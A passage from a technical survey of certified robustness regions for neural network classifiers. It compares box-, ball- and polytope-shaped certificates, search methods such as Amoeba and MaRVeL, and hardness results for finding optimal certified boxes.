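| Fashion-MNIST, 1024 | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, 1024 | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

Both columns of each pair use the same bound propagation, so the ratios measure only the benefit of letting edge lengths differ. That benefit is small for ordinary networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and much larger for networks trained against attacks. The shortest edge does not get longer, because no certified centred box can have a shortest edge longer than that of the largest certified cube.

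The comparison does not show how far either region falls short of the true decision boundary. Among the attack-trained MNIST networks, the cube shrinks from 0.0692 to 0.0436 as the layers widen, although accuracy rises slightly. The wider networks may be less robust, but bounds also loosen in wide layers, which could explain part of the drop. A box is also only indirect evidence about the shape of the decision boundary, because the search can follow only the bounds, which Liu and colleagues describe as an envelope of that boundary.

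Liu and colleagues also compared the shapes of boxes around different images. For a linear classifier, these shapes are all the same. For the MNIST network with 300 neurons per layer, the average cosine similarity between the half-widths of two boxes was 0.977 after ordinary training and 0.996 after attack training, where 1 means identical proportions. Random lists of half-widths would have a similarity of about 0.75. The researchers concluded that some pixels are consistently more robust than others, and suggested using the common proportions as a starting point for new images.

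Li and colleagues dispute this reading because long edges dominate cosine similarity, while the pixels that matter most to the decision tend to have short edges. They instead used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much width must be moved between pixels to turn one pattern into another. For an attack-trained convolutional network on MNIST, the average distance between box shapes was 0.057, larger than the 0.045 they measured between images of different digits. Their results for fully connected networks on MNIST still support Liu and colleagues' claim that attack training makes the shapes more alike, and the disagreement is mainly about convolutional networks.

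### Separate limits on the two sides

Li and colleagues let each interval extend further on one side of the input than on the other, so a boundary on one side no longer limits growth on the opposite side. Their system, Amoeba, gives feature i a left tolerance s_i and a right tolerance t_i and minimises −Σ log(s_i + t_i). It bounds the scores layer by layer with plain intervals and handles convolutional layers directly. It again uses an augmented Lagrangian with a final shrinking loop, but now optimises 2d variables.

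The new objective depends only on the sum of the two tolerances, so one of them can fall to zero without making the logarithm infinite. A volume-optimal box can therefore have the input on one of its faces, as in the off-centre example of the previous section. The box can also extend without limit in a direction that never changes the classification. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels numbers above 100 as large, where the input 101 has a left tolerance of 1 and an infinite right tolerance. Their optimisation problem includes no range limits, so a largest volume may not exist.

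The experiments used 2,000 correctly classified images per dataset. On an ordinarily trained Fashion-MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, the geometric mean of the box's edge lengths was 1.41 times the cube's and 1.33 times the centred box's. The search took 1.53 seconds per image, compared with 1.43 for the centred box and 1.23 for the cube.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen later rebuilt the method on top of Liu and colleagues' code, which uses linear bounds. Across seven networks, the average edge of the off-centre boxes ranged from 2% shorter to 14% longer than that of the centred boxes. The networks, bounds and measure all differ from those in the original test, so both results can be right, but allowing off-centre boxes does not guarantee a large gain.

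Li and colleagues also used the boxes to improve attacks by restricting them to the pixels with the narrowest intervals. Against a convolutional MNIST network, the C&W attack succeeded on every image with or without this restriction. The total change over all pixels fell from 28.8 to 22.7 with centred boxes and to 19.5 with off-centre ones. The largest change to a single pixel rose from 0.58 to 0.87 and 1.11 respectively, so the changes became more concentrated. For attacks that cap the change to each pixel, the boxes made almost no difference on MNIST. On a fully connected SVHN network, however, a capped version of projected gradient descent succeeded on every image with a total change of 332.2 using centred boxes and 327.2 using off-centre ones, down from 521.5.

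### MaRVeL's objective and verifier

MaRVeL maximises a p-norm of the edge lengths, which is the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers. The implementation supports p = 1, so in practice it maximises total width. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen require p to be at least 1, which excludes the values that correspond to volume (p = 0) and minimum width (p = minus infinity).

Maximizing volume favors lengthening the shortest edges, because log volume is the sum of the log e_i, and the gradient of log e_i is 1/e_i. The gradient of total width is the same for every edge, so maximizing total width doesn't favor short ones.

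The main departure from the earlier systems is the verifier. MaRVeL turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU with input z between l and u gets an output r and a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

- r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z
- r ≤ u·a
- r ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The constraints force r to equal z when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0, so the program reproduces the ReLU exactly. For each rival class, a solver minimises the difference between the two scores over the whole box, which gives a tighter bound than bounding each score separately. The solver returns the smallest margin and the inputs where it occurs, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call the weakest points.

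Solving these programs at every step is slow, so MaRVeL takes shortcuts. A fast incomplete verifier first rules out rivals that cannot win anywhere in the box. In the experiments, at most 200 ReLUs per layer get a switch, linear bounds cover the others, and the solver stops after 100 seconds. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen state that these shortcuts can reduce accuracy but preserve soundness. If the solver runs out of time, soundness requires using its proven lower bound on the margin, because the box might contain a point with a smaller margin than any found so far.

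### How weakest points guide the search

The solver's answer has no useful derivative, so Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen differentiate the network instead, using ordinary backpropagation to compute the gradient of the margin at each weakest point. MaRVeL combines this gradient with the gradient of total width and moves the ends of every interval a small step. If several weakest points matter, it gives more weight to those with smaller margins.

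The rule applies the same margin gradient to both ends of an interval. This is a heuristic, because if the weakest point is at the upper end, moving the lower end slightly does not change the smallest margin.

In the linear example, the margin falls by 4 per unit of feature 1 and by 1 per unit of feature 2. With MaRVeL's starting weights, the first step lowers the lower ends of both intervals and raises the upper end of feature 2's interval. It would also lower the upper end of feature 1's interval, but the box must contain the input, so that end stays where it is. The search therefore moves towards a box with no upward tolerance in feature 1, which is what maximising total width requires.

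MaRVeL reduces the weight on the margin whenever growth becomes too slow or a candidate box fails. This lets it try extending ends that the margin gradient had held back.

### How counterexamples freeze edges

When the verifier finds an adversarial example in a candidate box, MaRVeL goes back to the last certified box. It then identifies which newly extended ends brought the adversarial example into the box and freezes them at their last certified values. The other ends can keep moving outward.

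Freezing a single end would be enough to exclude one adversarial example. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that freezing as few ends as possible leads to a maximal box, provided that the steps are small, the verifier is exact and the search continues until every end is frozen. That rule was too slow in practice, because adversarial examples cluster and the next candidate usually contained another one nearby. Within an hour, the less restrictive rules they tried produced boxes with at most 80% of the average edge length obtained by freezing every end involved. They therefore froze every end involved, although they have no proof that this leads to a maximal box.

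With many features, one failure can freeze many interval ends at once. If the margin is nearly linear inside the box, it is smallest at a corner, and every interval that has just grown towards that corner is frozen at that end. The opposite ends remain free and can often grow without lowering the minimum margin.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen trace the process for the input (0.075, 0.93) to a two-feature network whose inputs range from −1 to 1. By step 25, the upper end of feature 2 has reached its limit of 1. A failure at step 89 freezes the upper end of feature 1 at 0.878 and the lower end of feature 2 at 0.649, and another at step 90 freezes the lower end of feature 1 at 0.065. The final box measures 0.813 by 0.351, and the average edge of the optimal box is only 7% longer.

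### How much of the gain comes from the verifier

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen measure boxes by average edge length, which they call average diameter. With two features, they could find the optimum by searching a fine grid. Over 100 inputs, their method, MaRVeL, reached 93% of the optimal average diameter, while the earlier methods reached at most 26%. MaRVeL took 12.1 seconds per input, compared with 7.8 for the earlier methods.

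They also measured the largest cube that each verifier could certify. CROWN, the linear-bound verifier used in their versions of the earlier methods, certified cubes with half the edge length of those certified by the mixed-integer verifier. Finding the largest cube takes only a binary search, so this difference comes from the verifier. The verifier therefore accounts for a factor of about 2 in the gap of about 3.6, and the search, the objective and the shape of the box account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

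They ran the same comparison on seven fully connected networks across four datasets, with 50 inputs per network and a time limit of one hour. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, contain images. The fourth dataset describes harmless and malicious PDF files by 135 features. MaRVeL's boxes had an average edge 5.1 times as long as that of the earlier methods' boxes, and its verifier's cubes were 3.3 times as large as CROWN's.

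The table compares MaRVeL with the off-centre method of Li and colleagues, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen rebuilt. For each network, dividing the first ratio by the second gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference between the methods is not due to the verifier.

| Network | MaRVeL's average edge | Off-centre method's average edge | Ratio | Ratio of the verifiers' cubes | Remaining factor |
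|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files, 3×50 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| PDF files, 3×100 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, 3×50 | 0.196 | 0.027 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, 3×100 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3×50 | 0.191 | 0.029 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3×250 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 3×400 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

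On the three smallest networks, the search and the objective account for the remaining factor of about 2.4. On the larger ones, the better verifier accounts for most or all of the gain. The CIFAR-10 row is imprecise because rounding could put its cube ratio between about 6 and 10. The division also assumes that loose bounds reduce the certified size of a long box no more than that of a cube. Linear bounds loosen as edges grow, so the verifier's true share of the gain is probably larger.

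Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested the verifier directly on the small MNIST network. They kept the search and the objective fixed and raised the number of exactly encoded ReLUs per layer from 10 to 50. This produced larger boxes but increased the running time.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also tested the effect of freezing edges during the search by comparing the full system with a version that stopped at the first failed candidate. Over twelve networks, five of them convolutional, freezing made the average edge 1.8 times as long. The gain varied widely. It was 8% to 30% on six of the seven fully connected networks, but the edges became about three times as long on CIFAR-10 and four times as long on a convolutional MNIST network. Extra time alone does not explain the gain, because a version that kept running without freezing did about as well as the one that stopped.

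MaRVeL takes longer to find its longer edges. On the fully connected networks, it took 19.9 times as long as the earlier methods, or 6.5 times if it stopped at the first failure. The 19.9 is a ratio of average times, and the ratio varies widely between networks. On the smaller PDF network, MaRVeL took 41.8 minutes and the centred method took 0.11 minutes, a ratio of 380. On CIFAR-10, MaRVeL took about seven times as long as the off-centre method.

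### The objective that no experiment isolates

The earlier methods, as published, maximise volume, but Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen judge them by average edge length, which MaRVeL maximises. This puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage even if everything else is equal. In the centred example of the previous section, the box of largest area has a total width of 5 when 8 is possible. A method with a perfect verifier and a perfect search for volume would therefore score 62.5% of the optimum on this measure.

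The remaining factor of 2.4 on the small networks could come from a better search, a different objective or both. Isolating the objective's effect would require running MaRVeL's verifier with the logarithmic objective, or Liu and colleagues' program with total width. The published experiments include neither comparison.

A longer average edge also does not imply a larger volume or a longer shortest edge, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report neither for their boxes. This matters in their two-feature trace, where the final box is 0.813 wide in feature 1 but its lower face is only 0.01 from the input. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.02 in either direction can therefore leave the certified region, even though the box is within 7% of the optimum by average edge length.

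The choice of objective can also affect what a box suggests about the network. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen averaged each pixel's interval width over 50 images. The earlier methods gave the widest intervals to background pixels, whereas MaRVeL gave some of the widest to pixels in the digit or garment. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen consider MaRVeL's pattern the more accurate picture of the network's robustness. The more exact verifier supports that view. But maximizing total width also lets the search widen some pixels' intervals by keeping others narrower, so the change in pattern may come partly from the objective.

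## Maximising the minimum width, and why maximum volume is hard to compute

The search programs of Liu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen each return a certified box, but none can show that no better box exists. In two papers from 2026, Merkouris Papamichail, Konstantinos Varsos, Giorgos Flouris and João Marques-Silva study when such a guarantee is practical, judged by the number of oracle calls it needs. The answer depends on how the box's size is measured.

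In *Interval Certifications*, Papamichail and colleagues find the largest centred cube with a logarithmic number of calls, and they prove strong intractability results for finding an optimal certified box in general. In *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?*, Papamichail and colleagues introduce a measure called the apothem and compute a box with the largest apothem in a number of calls that grows linearly with the diameter of the input domain. They also prove that no algorithm working through an oracle can find the box of largest volume, even if the calls take no time. For pixels with 256 possible values, this must be a claim about running time, because a program with unlimited time could test every box.

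### Refine and verify

The simplest way to change a box on a grid of possible values is to move one face outward by one grid step. Papamichail and colleagues define operators for moving through the lattice of boxes and run them in a "refine and verify" loop. Each pass uses an operator to generate a box, checks it with the verifier, and uses the result to choose the next box. With a formal verifier, the loop is guaranteed to end at a maximal box.

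The classifier with the rule 4δ1 + δ2 ≤ 4 shows how a loop of this kind can run. The loop uses centred boxes and increases the half-widths (δ1, δ2) in steps of 0.5, alternating between the features. The boxes (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) pass. The next box, (1, 0.5), fails because 4δ1 + δ2 is 4.5, so feature 1 stays at 0.5. Feature 2 then grows to 2 and fails at 2.5. After seven calls, the loop has found the box of largest area, (0.5, 2).

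Such a loop needs few verifier calls because it never has to retry a failed extension. The box only grows, so moving the same face outward later would give a box that contains the failed one, along with its adversarial example. For larger problems, a program can take one face at a time, hold the others fixed, and use bisection to find the farthest position at which the verifier still certifies the box. In an image with 784 pixels and 256 values per pixel, each face has at most 256 possible positions, so eight calls are enough to place it. The box has 1,568 faces, so this takes at most 12,544 calls, or about three and a half hours at one second per call.

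The result is maximal but may be far from optimal. In the two-feature example, suppose the loop grows feature 1 as far as it can before growing feature 2. It reaches half-widths of 1 and 0, which use the whole budget, so feature 2 cannot vary at all. This box is also maximal, but its area is zero. Finding a better box may require pulling one face in so that another can move out, and a loop that only grows the box never does this.

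The guarantee also needs a verifier that always reaches an answer. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) records four outcomes for verifiers run on cubes: robust, non-robust, timeout and unknown. The last two mean that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample within the time limit. A search program can treat either one as a failed check and leave the face where it is. The final box is still certified, but it may not be maximal, because a face may have stopped where the verifier reached no answer.

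### Cubes form a chain

Bisection finds the largest centred cube in few verifier calls because the cubes are nested. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a search of this type for a verifier that can time out. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound on the largest certifiable radius, and begins by halving the interval between them. It stops when the interval is shorter than a chosen precision or the time budget runs out. A call can also reuse conflicts, which are combinations of cases that the solver ruled out in earlier calls. This reuse saves work that the number of verifier calls doesn't measure.

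The same method works for any family of boxes with fixed proportions. If an engineer gives feature 2 four times the tolerance of feature 1, the boxes with those proportions are nested, and bisection finds the largest. The problem becomes difficult when the program also has to find the proportions.

### The apothem

The apothem of a regular polygon is the distance from its centre to the middle of a side, so a square with sides of length 2 has an apothem of 1. For a box, the counterpart is either the distance from the input to the nearest face or half the shortest edge. These can differ when the input is not at the box's centre. Papamichail and colleagues report their experimental gain as minimum edge length, which suggests the second meaning, but the linear number of calls fits the first better, as a small construction shows.

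Suppose a classifier keeps its label as long as at least one feature is unchanged, and changes it once every feature has moved, in any direction. Any box whose edges all have positive length then contains an input with another label. Now suppose the label also holds when the features move in one particular combination of directions, such as feature 1 up, feature 2 down and so on. A box that extends in exactly those directions can then reach the limits of the range without the label changing, so the best shortest edge rises from zero to the full distance available.

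With d features there are 2^d combinations of directions. A box that covers two of them contains an adversarial example whether or not one of the two is the exception, so the verifier rejects it. The program therefore has to check each combination separately, which takes up to 1,048,576 calls for 20 features. The distance to the nearest face, however, is zero with or without the exception, and one call on the smallest cube is enough to establish that.

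This evidence suggests that how hard the optimum is to compute depends on whether the boxes that determine it are nested. The best distance to the nearest face depends only on cubes centred on the input, which are nested, whereas the best shortest edge depends on cubes that can sit in many positions around the input, which are not.

If the apothem is the distance to the nearest face, bisection would need even fewer calls than the linear number in the paper. The difference may matter little in practice. A program that grows the cube one step at a time needs at most 255 calls for pixels with 256 values, and usually far fewer. Liu and colleagues' best cube for their MNIST example on an attack-trained network had a half-width of 0.0284 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is about seven steps. Growing the cube to that size would take eight calls, of which the last fails. Bisection over all 256 radii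 also takes eight, and its first call checks a cube that covers half the range or more.

The running time also depends on how the diameter is measured. The domain of 28-by-28 images has a diameter of 255 steps if distance is the largest change in any pixel, and 199,920 if it is the sum of the changes. At one second per call, a number of calls linear in the diameter takes little time in the first case and days in the second.

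Once the program has the largest cube, it can extend the faces one by one in the features that still have slack, until the box is maximal. For an image, this takes at most 12,544 more calls.

### Why the largest volume can take so many calls

The next argument illustrates how volume defeats a search of this kind. It is separate from the proofs by Papamichail and colleagues.

In this example, there are d features, where d is even, and each takes a whole-number value from 0 to 255. The input is at zero, and boxes grow upwards from it, each described by a list of edge lengths. The label changes when the sum of the features reaches 3d/2. With two features, the threshold is 3. The 1-by-1 box is safe because its largest sum is 2, and no certified box has a larger area. The 1-by-2 box fails only because of its top corner, (1, 2), and the 2-by-1 box fails only because of (2, 1). If either corner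 kept its label, the corresponding box would have the largest area, so a program must check both corners to find the optimum.

With 20 features, the threshold is 30. The best certified boxes have nine edges of length 2 and eleven of length 1, with volume 2^9 = 512. A box with ten edges of each length has volume 1,024, but it can't be certified because the sum at its top corner is exactly 30. Every other point in the box has a smaller sum. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten longer edges, and each gives a box with a different top corner.

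Each question can settle at most one of these corners. If a box contains two of them, the verifier returns "no" even if one is an exception, because the other is adversarial. The verifier may also return an adversarial example, but in the worst case it returns the other corner. The program must therefore check all 184,756 corners before it can rule out a box with twice the volume of its best one.

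The table compares the number of calls for the largest volume with the number sufficient for a maximal box. Both counts are for the setting where each feature has only an upper face to place.

| Features | Calls for a maximal box | Calls for the largest volume | Time for the largest volume at one second per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 252 | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 160 | 184,756 | 2 days |
| 30 | 240 | 155,117,520 | 5 years |
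| 40 | 320 | 137,846,528,820 | 4,400 years |

Here as well, the maximal box may have far less volume than the best box. With 20 features, a loop could set every edge to 1 and then add the remaining nine units to feature 1's edge. That edge would be 10, giving a volume of 10, compared with 512 for the best box.

A small neural network can have exactly this behaviour. For 20 features, let the margin be 29.5 minus the sum of the features, plus a bump that equals 1 at the exceptional corner a and 0 at every other grid point. The bump is the larger of 0 and 1 − Σ|x_i − a_i|. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, and the whole network needs 42 ReLUs.

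Anyone who reads the network's weights can find a immediately, so the count applies only to programs that learn about the network by querying boxes. It does not apply to MaRVeL, which differentiates the network. Access to the weights does not make the general problem easy, because a program that always found the certified box of largest volume would also determine whether the label is constant over the whole domain, which is itself a verification problem.

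The theorem of Papamichail and colleagues is about oracle-based algorithms in general, whereas this illustration uses a grid and boxes anchored at a corner. Both remain valid even if the oracle answers instantly, because making 184,756 calls still takes 184,756 steps.

### Whether an approximate answer is easier

Missing the exceptional corner reduces the volume by a factor of 2, but with 20 features this is a difference of only 3.5% in the geometric mean of the edge lengths. Few users would run a program for two days to gain that. The hardness of finding the exact optimum would matter little if a program could always get close to it.

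A variation on the construction shows that no program restricted to questions about boxes can always do so. The input again has 784 features, each with a range of 0 to 255 and a value of zero. The label changes when more than 196 features (a quarter of them) have moved by more than one step. The certified box with the largest volume has the full edge of 255 for 196 features and an edge of 1 for the rest. The geometric mean of its edges is the fourth root of 255, or about 4.

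Now suppose the label also holds whenever all the features that moved by more than one step belong to a secret set of 392 features, half of the total. The best box then lets all 392 range freely, and the geometric mean rises to about 16. A question about a box reveals the secret set only if the box gives at least 197 features an edge above 1 and all of those features belong to the set. Each question therefore rules out at most a tiny share of the possible sets, and a program needs more than 10^73 questions to rule them all out. Until then, it cannot guarantee a geometric mean within a factor of 4 of the best.

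These constructions are worst cases, and the networks in them were not produced by training. A simple formula gives the volume-optimal box for a linear classifier, and gradient search probably works well on a network that is almost linear near the input. Hardness results of this kind rule out a guarantee for every network, but they don't determine how close existing programs come to the optimum on ordinary ones.

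### What one call costs

The counts so far assume that every call takes the same amount of computation, but a single call can take a great deal. Froese, Grillo and Skutella, in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, prove that verification is coNP-hard for a general class of input domains. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, later examine how the difficulty depends on the number of features d and the number of layers ℓ. They consider the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network with a single output is positive anywhere, which is the complement of a basic verification question.

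A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each one. A brute-force program visits the regions one at a time and solves a small linear problem in each. For a network with d input features, n neurons per hidden layer, and ℓ layers including the output layer, the number of regions can grow like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. A network with 20 features and one hidden layer of 50 neurons can have about 114 trillion regions.

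Froese and colleagues prove that this brute-force method is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This widely used assumption implies that certain logic puzzles have no algorithm much faster than exponential. Under standard assumptions, they also rule out any algorithm whose running time is a fixed-degree polynomial in the network's size multiplied by some function of d. Verification is therefore easier when there are few features, but d stays in the exponent of the running time.

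The number of calls to the verifier is independent of the difficulty of each call. In the illustration with 20 features there are many calls, but each is easy because the verifier only has to check the top of the box. With a deep network and a single feature, a box is an interval, and bisection finds both ends of the best one in a few calls, but each call can be hard. Froese and colleagues show that deciding positivity is NP-hard even with one feature if the number of layers can grow. A faster verifier helps in the second case but doesn't reduce the number of calls in the first.

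Finding an apothem-optimal box takes a linear number of verifier calls, so it is fast only if each call runs quickly.

### Boxes outside which the label must change

Papamichail and colleagues also consider the converse problem. They call a certified box a sound certification, and they call a box around the input a complete certification if the label is certain to differ everywhere outside it. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers. The second paper calls a box that includes all instances of a class a dual certification, which is equivalent.

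Every certified box lies inside every dual box, because a certified box contains only inputs with the original label and a dual box contains all such inputs. The smallest dual box therefore limits how far any certified box can extend, whichever program computes it.

In the two-feature example, let feature 1 fall by at most 4 and feature 2 by at most 1, with plenty of room for both to rise. Feature 1 can rise furthest without changing the label when feature 2 has fallen by 1, which raises the budget from 4 to 5 and allows a rise of 1.25. Feature 2 can rise furthest when feature 1 has fallen by 4, which allows a rise of 20. The smallest dual box therefore runs from −4 to 1.25 in feature 1 and from −1 to 20 in feature 2.

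| Measure | Best certified box | Upper bound from the dual box |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest face | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Shortest edge | 4.2 | 5.25 |
| Area | 20 | 110.25 |

As before, the distance row leaves out the faces at the bottom of each range. The bound is useful for the two widths but very loose for area, because the safe set here has a sloping edge and a box around it includes a large unsafe part. A gap between the certified box and the dual box can therefore come from the shape of the safe set rather than from a poor search.

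Finding the smallest dual box takes only a polynomial number of calls, according to Papamichail and colleagues, whereas finding the best certified box is intractable. The two problems differ because the intersection of two boxes is also a box. If two boxes each contain every input with the original label, so does their intersection, so there is one smallest dual box, and it is the best by volume, shortest edge and total width at once. Certified boxes would need the same property for unions, but the union of two boxes is generally not a box.

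The program can also find each face of the dual box separately. It checks whether any input with, say, pixel 17 brighter than 200 has the original label, and bisects on the threshold. With eight calls per face, an image again takes at most 12,544 calls. Each check is harder than one on a small cube, because the other 783 pixels can take any value.

That freedom may also make the dual box uninformative for images. For a linear classifier, the dual box excludes a value of one pixel only if that value lowers the score by more than the margin plus the most that changing the other 783 pixels could raise it. One pixel rarely has so much influence. If no pixel does, the smallest dual box is the whole domain, and the upper bound is the full range of a pixel. A dual box computed within a limited neighbourhood of the image would give a tighter bound, but only for certificates that stay in that neighbourhood.

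### The tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Papamichail and colleagues implemented their methods in a system called ParallelepipedoNN, whose code is public, and evaluated it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They report that the minimum edge length at least doubled in a preliminary comparison with existing work on the same datasets.

A doubling is hard to interpret without knowing what the rival methods were optimising. If they maximise volume, as Papamichail and colleagues write that most existing approaches do, the comparison uses a measure they were not designed to maximise. For a linear classifier, the best cube's shortest edge is longer than the volume-optimal box's by a factor equal to the largest weight divided by the average weight, ignoring signs. If 784 weights followed a bell curve around zero, that factor would be about four. Changing the objective could therefore produce more than the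 reported gain with the same verifier and an equally good search.

The difference could also come from the verifier. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's mixed-integer verifier certified cubes between 1.9 and 7.5 times as large as those of a linear-bound verifier on the same networks. An exact verifier would probably have a similar advantage over older programs that rely on loose bounds. For black pixels, another factor of two can arise if only one method cuts its boxes off at the end of the range.

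Comparing against methods that search for the largest centred cube would be much fairer, since they already maximise the distance to the nearest face. Any gain in that distance over a correct cube search must come from the verifier. A gain in the shortest edge could also come from moving the box off centre. Running a bisection over cubes with ParallelepipedoNN's verifier would separate these explanations and take about eight verifier calls per image.

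## Cubes, balls, polytopes and unions compared

The set of inputs on which a classifier keeps its label is rarely a box, so a ball, a polytope or a union of several regions may cover more of it than a box can. These shapes usually take more computation or are less convenient to use. Which shape covers the most depends on how the decision boundary lies relative to the feature axes.

### How the boundary decides which ball is largest

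Take a linear classifier with weights w_i and margin m at the input. The largest certified balls have these radii:

- cube: m / (sum of |w_i|)
- ℓ2 ball: m / √(sum of w_i²)
- ℓ1 ball: m / (largest |w_i|)

If all d weights equal 1, the radii are m/d, m/√d and m. The cube's corners are then at straight-line distance m/√d from the input, so the cube just fits inside the ℓ2 ball, which just fits inside the ℓ1 ball. The ℓ1 certificate therefore covers every input that the other two cover. Relative to the cube's volume, the volumes of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls grow like 2.07^d and 2.72^d, each divided by a factor of order √d. With 784 features, they are about 10^245 and 10^339 times the cube's volume.

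If the boundary is instead perpendicular to one axis at distance m, only one feature matters and all three balls have radius m. The nesting reverses, with the ℓ1 ball inside the ℓ2 ball and the ℓ2 ball inside the cube.

| Boundary | Cube | ℓ2 ball | ℓ1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, equal weights | 0.30m³ | 0.81m³ | 1.33m³ |
| Three features, perpendicular to one axis | 8m³ | 4.19m³ | 1.33m³ |
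| Two features, weights 4 and 1, margin 4 | 2.56 | 2.96 | 2 |

The last row shows the running example, whose rule is 4δ1 + δ2 ≤ 4. The disc has the largest area in this case, and none of the three shapes contains another.

When the shapes can be stretched along the axes, their order by volume is the same for every linear classifier with no zero weights. Measuring each feature by how much of the margin it uses makes all the weights equal, so the ℓ1 shape is again the largest. In the running example, the largest box has area 4, the largest ellipse 6.28 and the largest stretched diamond 8. That diamond is the set where 4|δ1| + |δ2| ≤ 4, which is also the union of all certified centred boxes.

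No single shape is best for every classifier, even if it can be stretched. If each feature has its own lower and upper threshold, the safe set is a box. When the input is at the centre of the box, the largest stretched ℓ1 ball around it fills only 1/d! of the box's volume, where d is the number of features. With three features, that is a sixth.

### The cube on a power-flow problem

Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEVIS*, compared the three balls on a small electricity grid. Their network takes the demand at three points and predicts the output of three generators, and the certified property is that each output stays within its generator's limits. To find the largest ball around a given demand, they use the same kind of mixed-integer program as MaRVeL to compute the nearest input that violates a limit. The distance to that input is the ball's radius.

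Chehade and colleagues report that the cube had the largest volume of the three shapes, but the radii in their table for the power-flow task suggest it had the smallest. The radii are 16.24 for the cube, 28.12 for the ℓ2 ball and 47.28 for the ℓ1 ball, which give volumes of about 34,000, 93,000 and 141,000. In three dimensions, the cube is larger than the ℓ2 ball only if the ball's radius is less than 1.24 times the cube's half-width. Here the ratio is 1.73, almost exactly the √3 expected for a boundary with equal weights. Such a boundary would be natural on a grid where generation has to match total demand, because one more megawatt of demand has much the same effect wherever it arises.

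The volume comparison and the table may concern different networks, since Chehade and colleagues trained five networks for the table. The cube's reported advantage is therefore weak evidence even for this one problem. The researchers also prefer cubes because adjacent cubes leave smaller gaps, which matters when a program collects many regions, whatever their volume.

### How linear bounds cut a polytope out of a box

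A polytope can come out of the proof itself, whereas the shape of a ball is fixed before the proof starts. In *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019) start from a ball of chosen radius ε, such as a cube. For each rival class, bound propagation gives a linear function that is never above the true margin over that rival in the starting region. Wherever in that region the function is positive, the true margin is too, so that rival cannot win.

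Each of these functions is positive on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With ten classes, there are nine rivals and therefore nine half-spaces. The part of the starting region that lies in all nine is certified, and if the starting region is a cube, this part is a polytope.

In the running example, an ordinary verifier rejects the whole cube with half-width 1 because its worst corner uses 5 when the budget is 4. Intersecting the cube with the half-space removes only a triangle of area 0.125 at that corner and leaves a certified polytope of area 3.875, compared with 2.56 for the best cube.

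The bound is exact in this example because the classifier is linear. For a neural network, a larger starting region loosens the bounds and moves the cuts closer to the input, so starting from a huge cube can leave a very small certified region.

Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk compare polytopes with other certificates by reducing each polytope to a certified radius, which is the smaller of ε and the distance from the input to the nearest cut. This distance is the value of the cut's linear function at the input divided by a norm of the function's coefficients (for a cube, the sum of their absolute values). As ε grows, the certified radius at first equals ε, then falls once the nearest cut is less than ε away.

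The polytope also speeds up the search for the best ε. Suppose the nearest cut lies at distance 1 − ε/2, so that the best ε is 2/3. At ε = 1, an ordinary verifier returns "unknown", which leaves a binary search with the whole range from 0 to 1. The polytope certifies a radius of 0.5, which narrows the range to between 0.5 and 1.

For images, the distance to a cut should count only changes that keep every pixel within its range. If the shortest route to a cut would push some pixels past their limits, the program holds those pixels at their limits and recomputes the route for the others. This usually takes no more than five rounds.

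The gain from this partial credit depends on the network. On fully connected MNIST networks with a starting half-width of 0.1, it raised the average certified half-width from 0.0021 to 0.0099 for a network with adversarial training, but only from 0.0871 to 0.0928 for one trained to be provable by linear bounds. A network with standard training had a certified half-width of zero with or without it, because its bounds were too loose to certify any region around the input. These averages come from a single starting radius per network. An ordinary verifier that searched for the best ε would reach the same radius, but in more steps. The radius also leaves out the part of the polytope outside the ball, which is the polytope's main geometric advantage.

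Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk also use the cuts in training. They penalize each of the closest cuts that lies within a chosen distance of the input. On a convolutional MNIST network with half-width 0.1, a version that also trained on adversarial examples had an error of 1.47% under an exact verifier, against 4.40% for a network trained with an earlier linear-bound method. Its error on unaltered images was also lower, at 0.48% against 1.21%. With larger cubes, of half-width 0.4, and another architecture, the better of the two polytope-based versions did worse than a training method based partly on plain intervals, with an exact robust error of 20.12% against 18.58%.

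### Boxes and polytopes around adversarial examples

Dimitrov and colleagues certify regions around adversarial examples, so every input in such a region gets the same wrong label. Their system, PARADE, first runs attacks and fits a box around thousands of the resulting adversarial examples. This box usually also contains inputs on which the attack fails, so PARADE has to shrink it.

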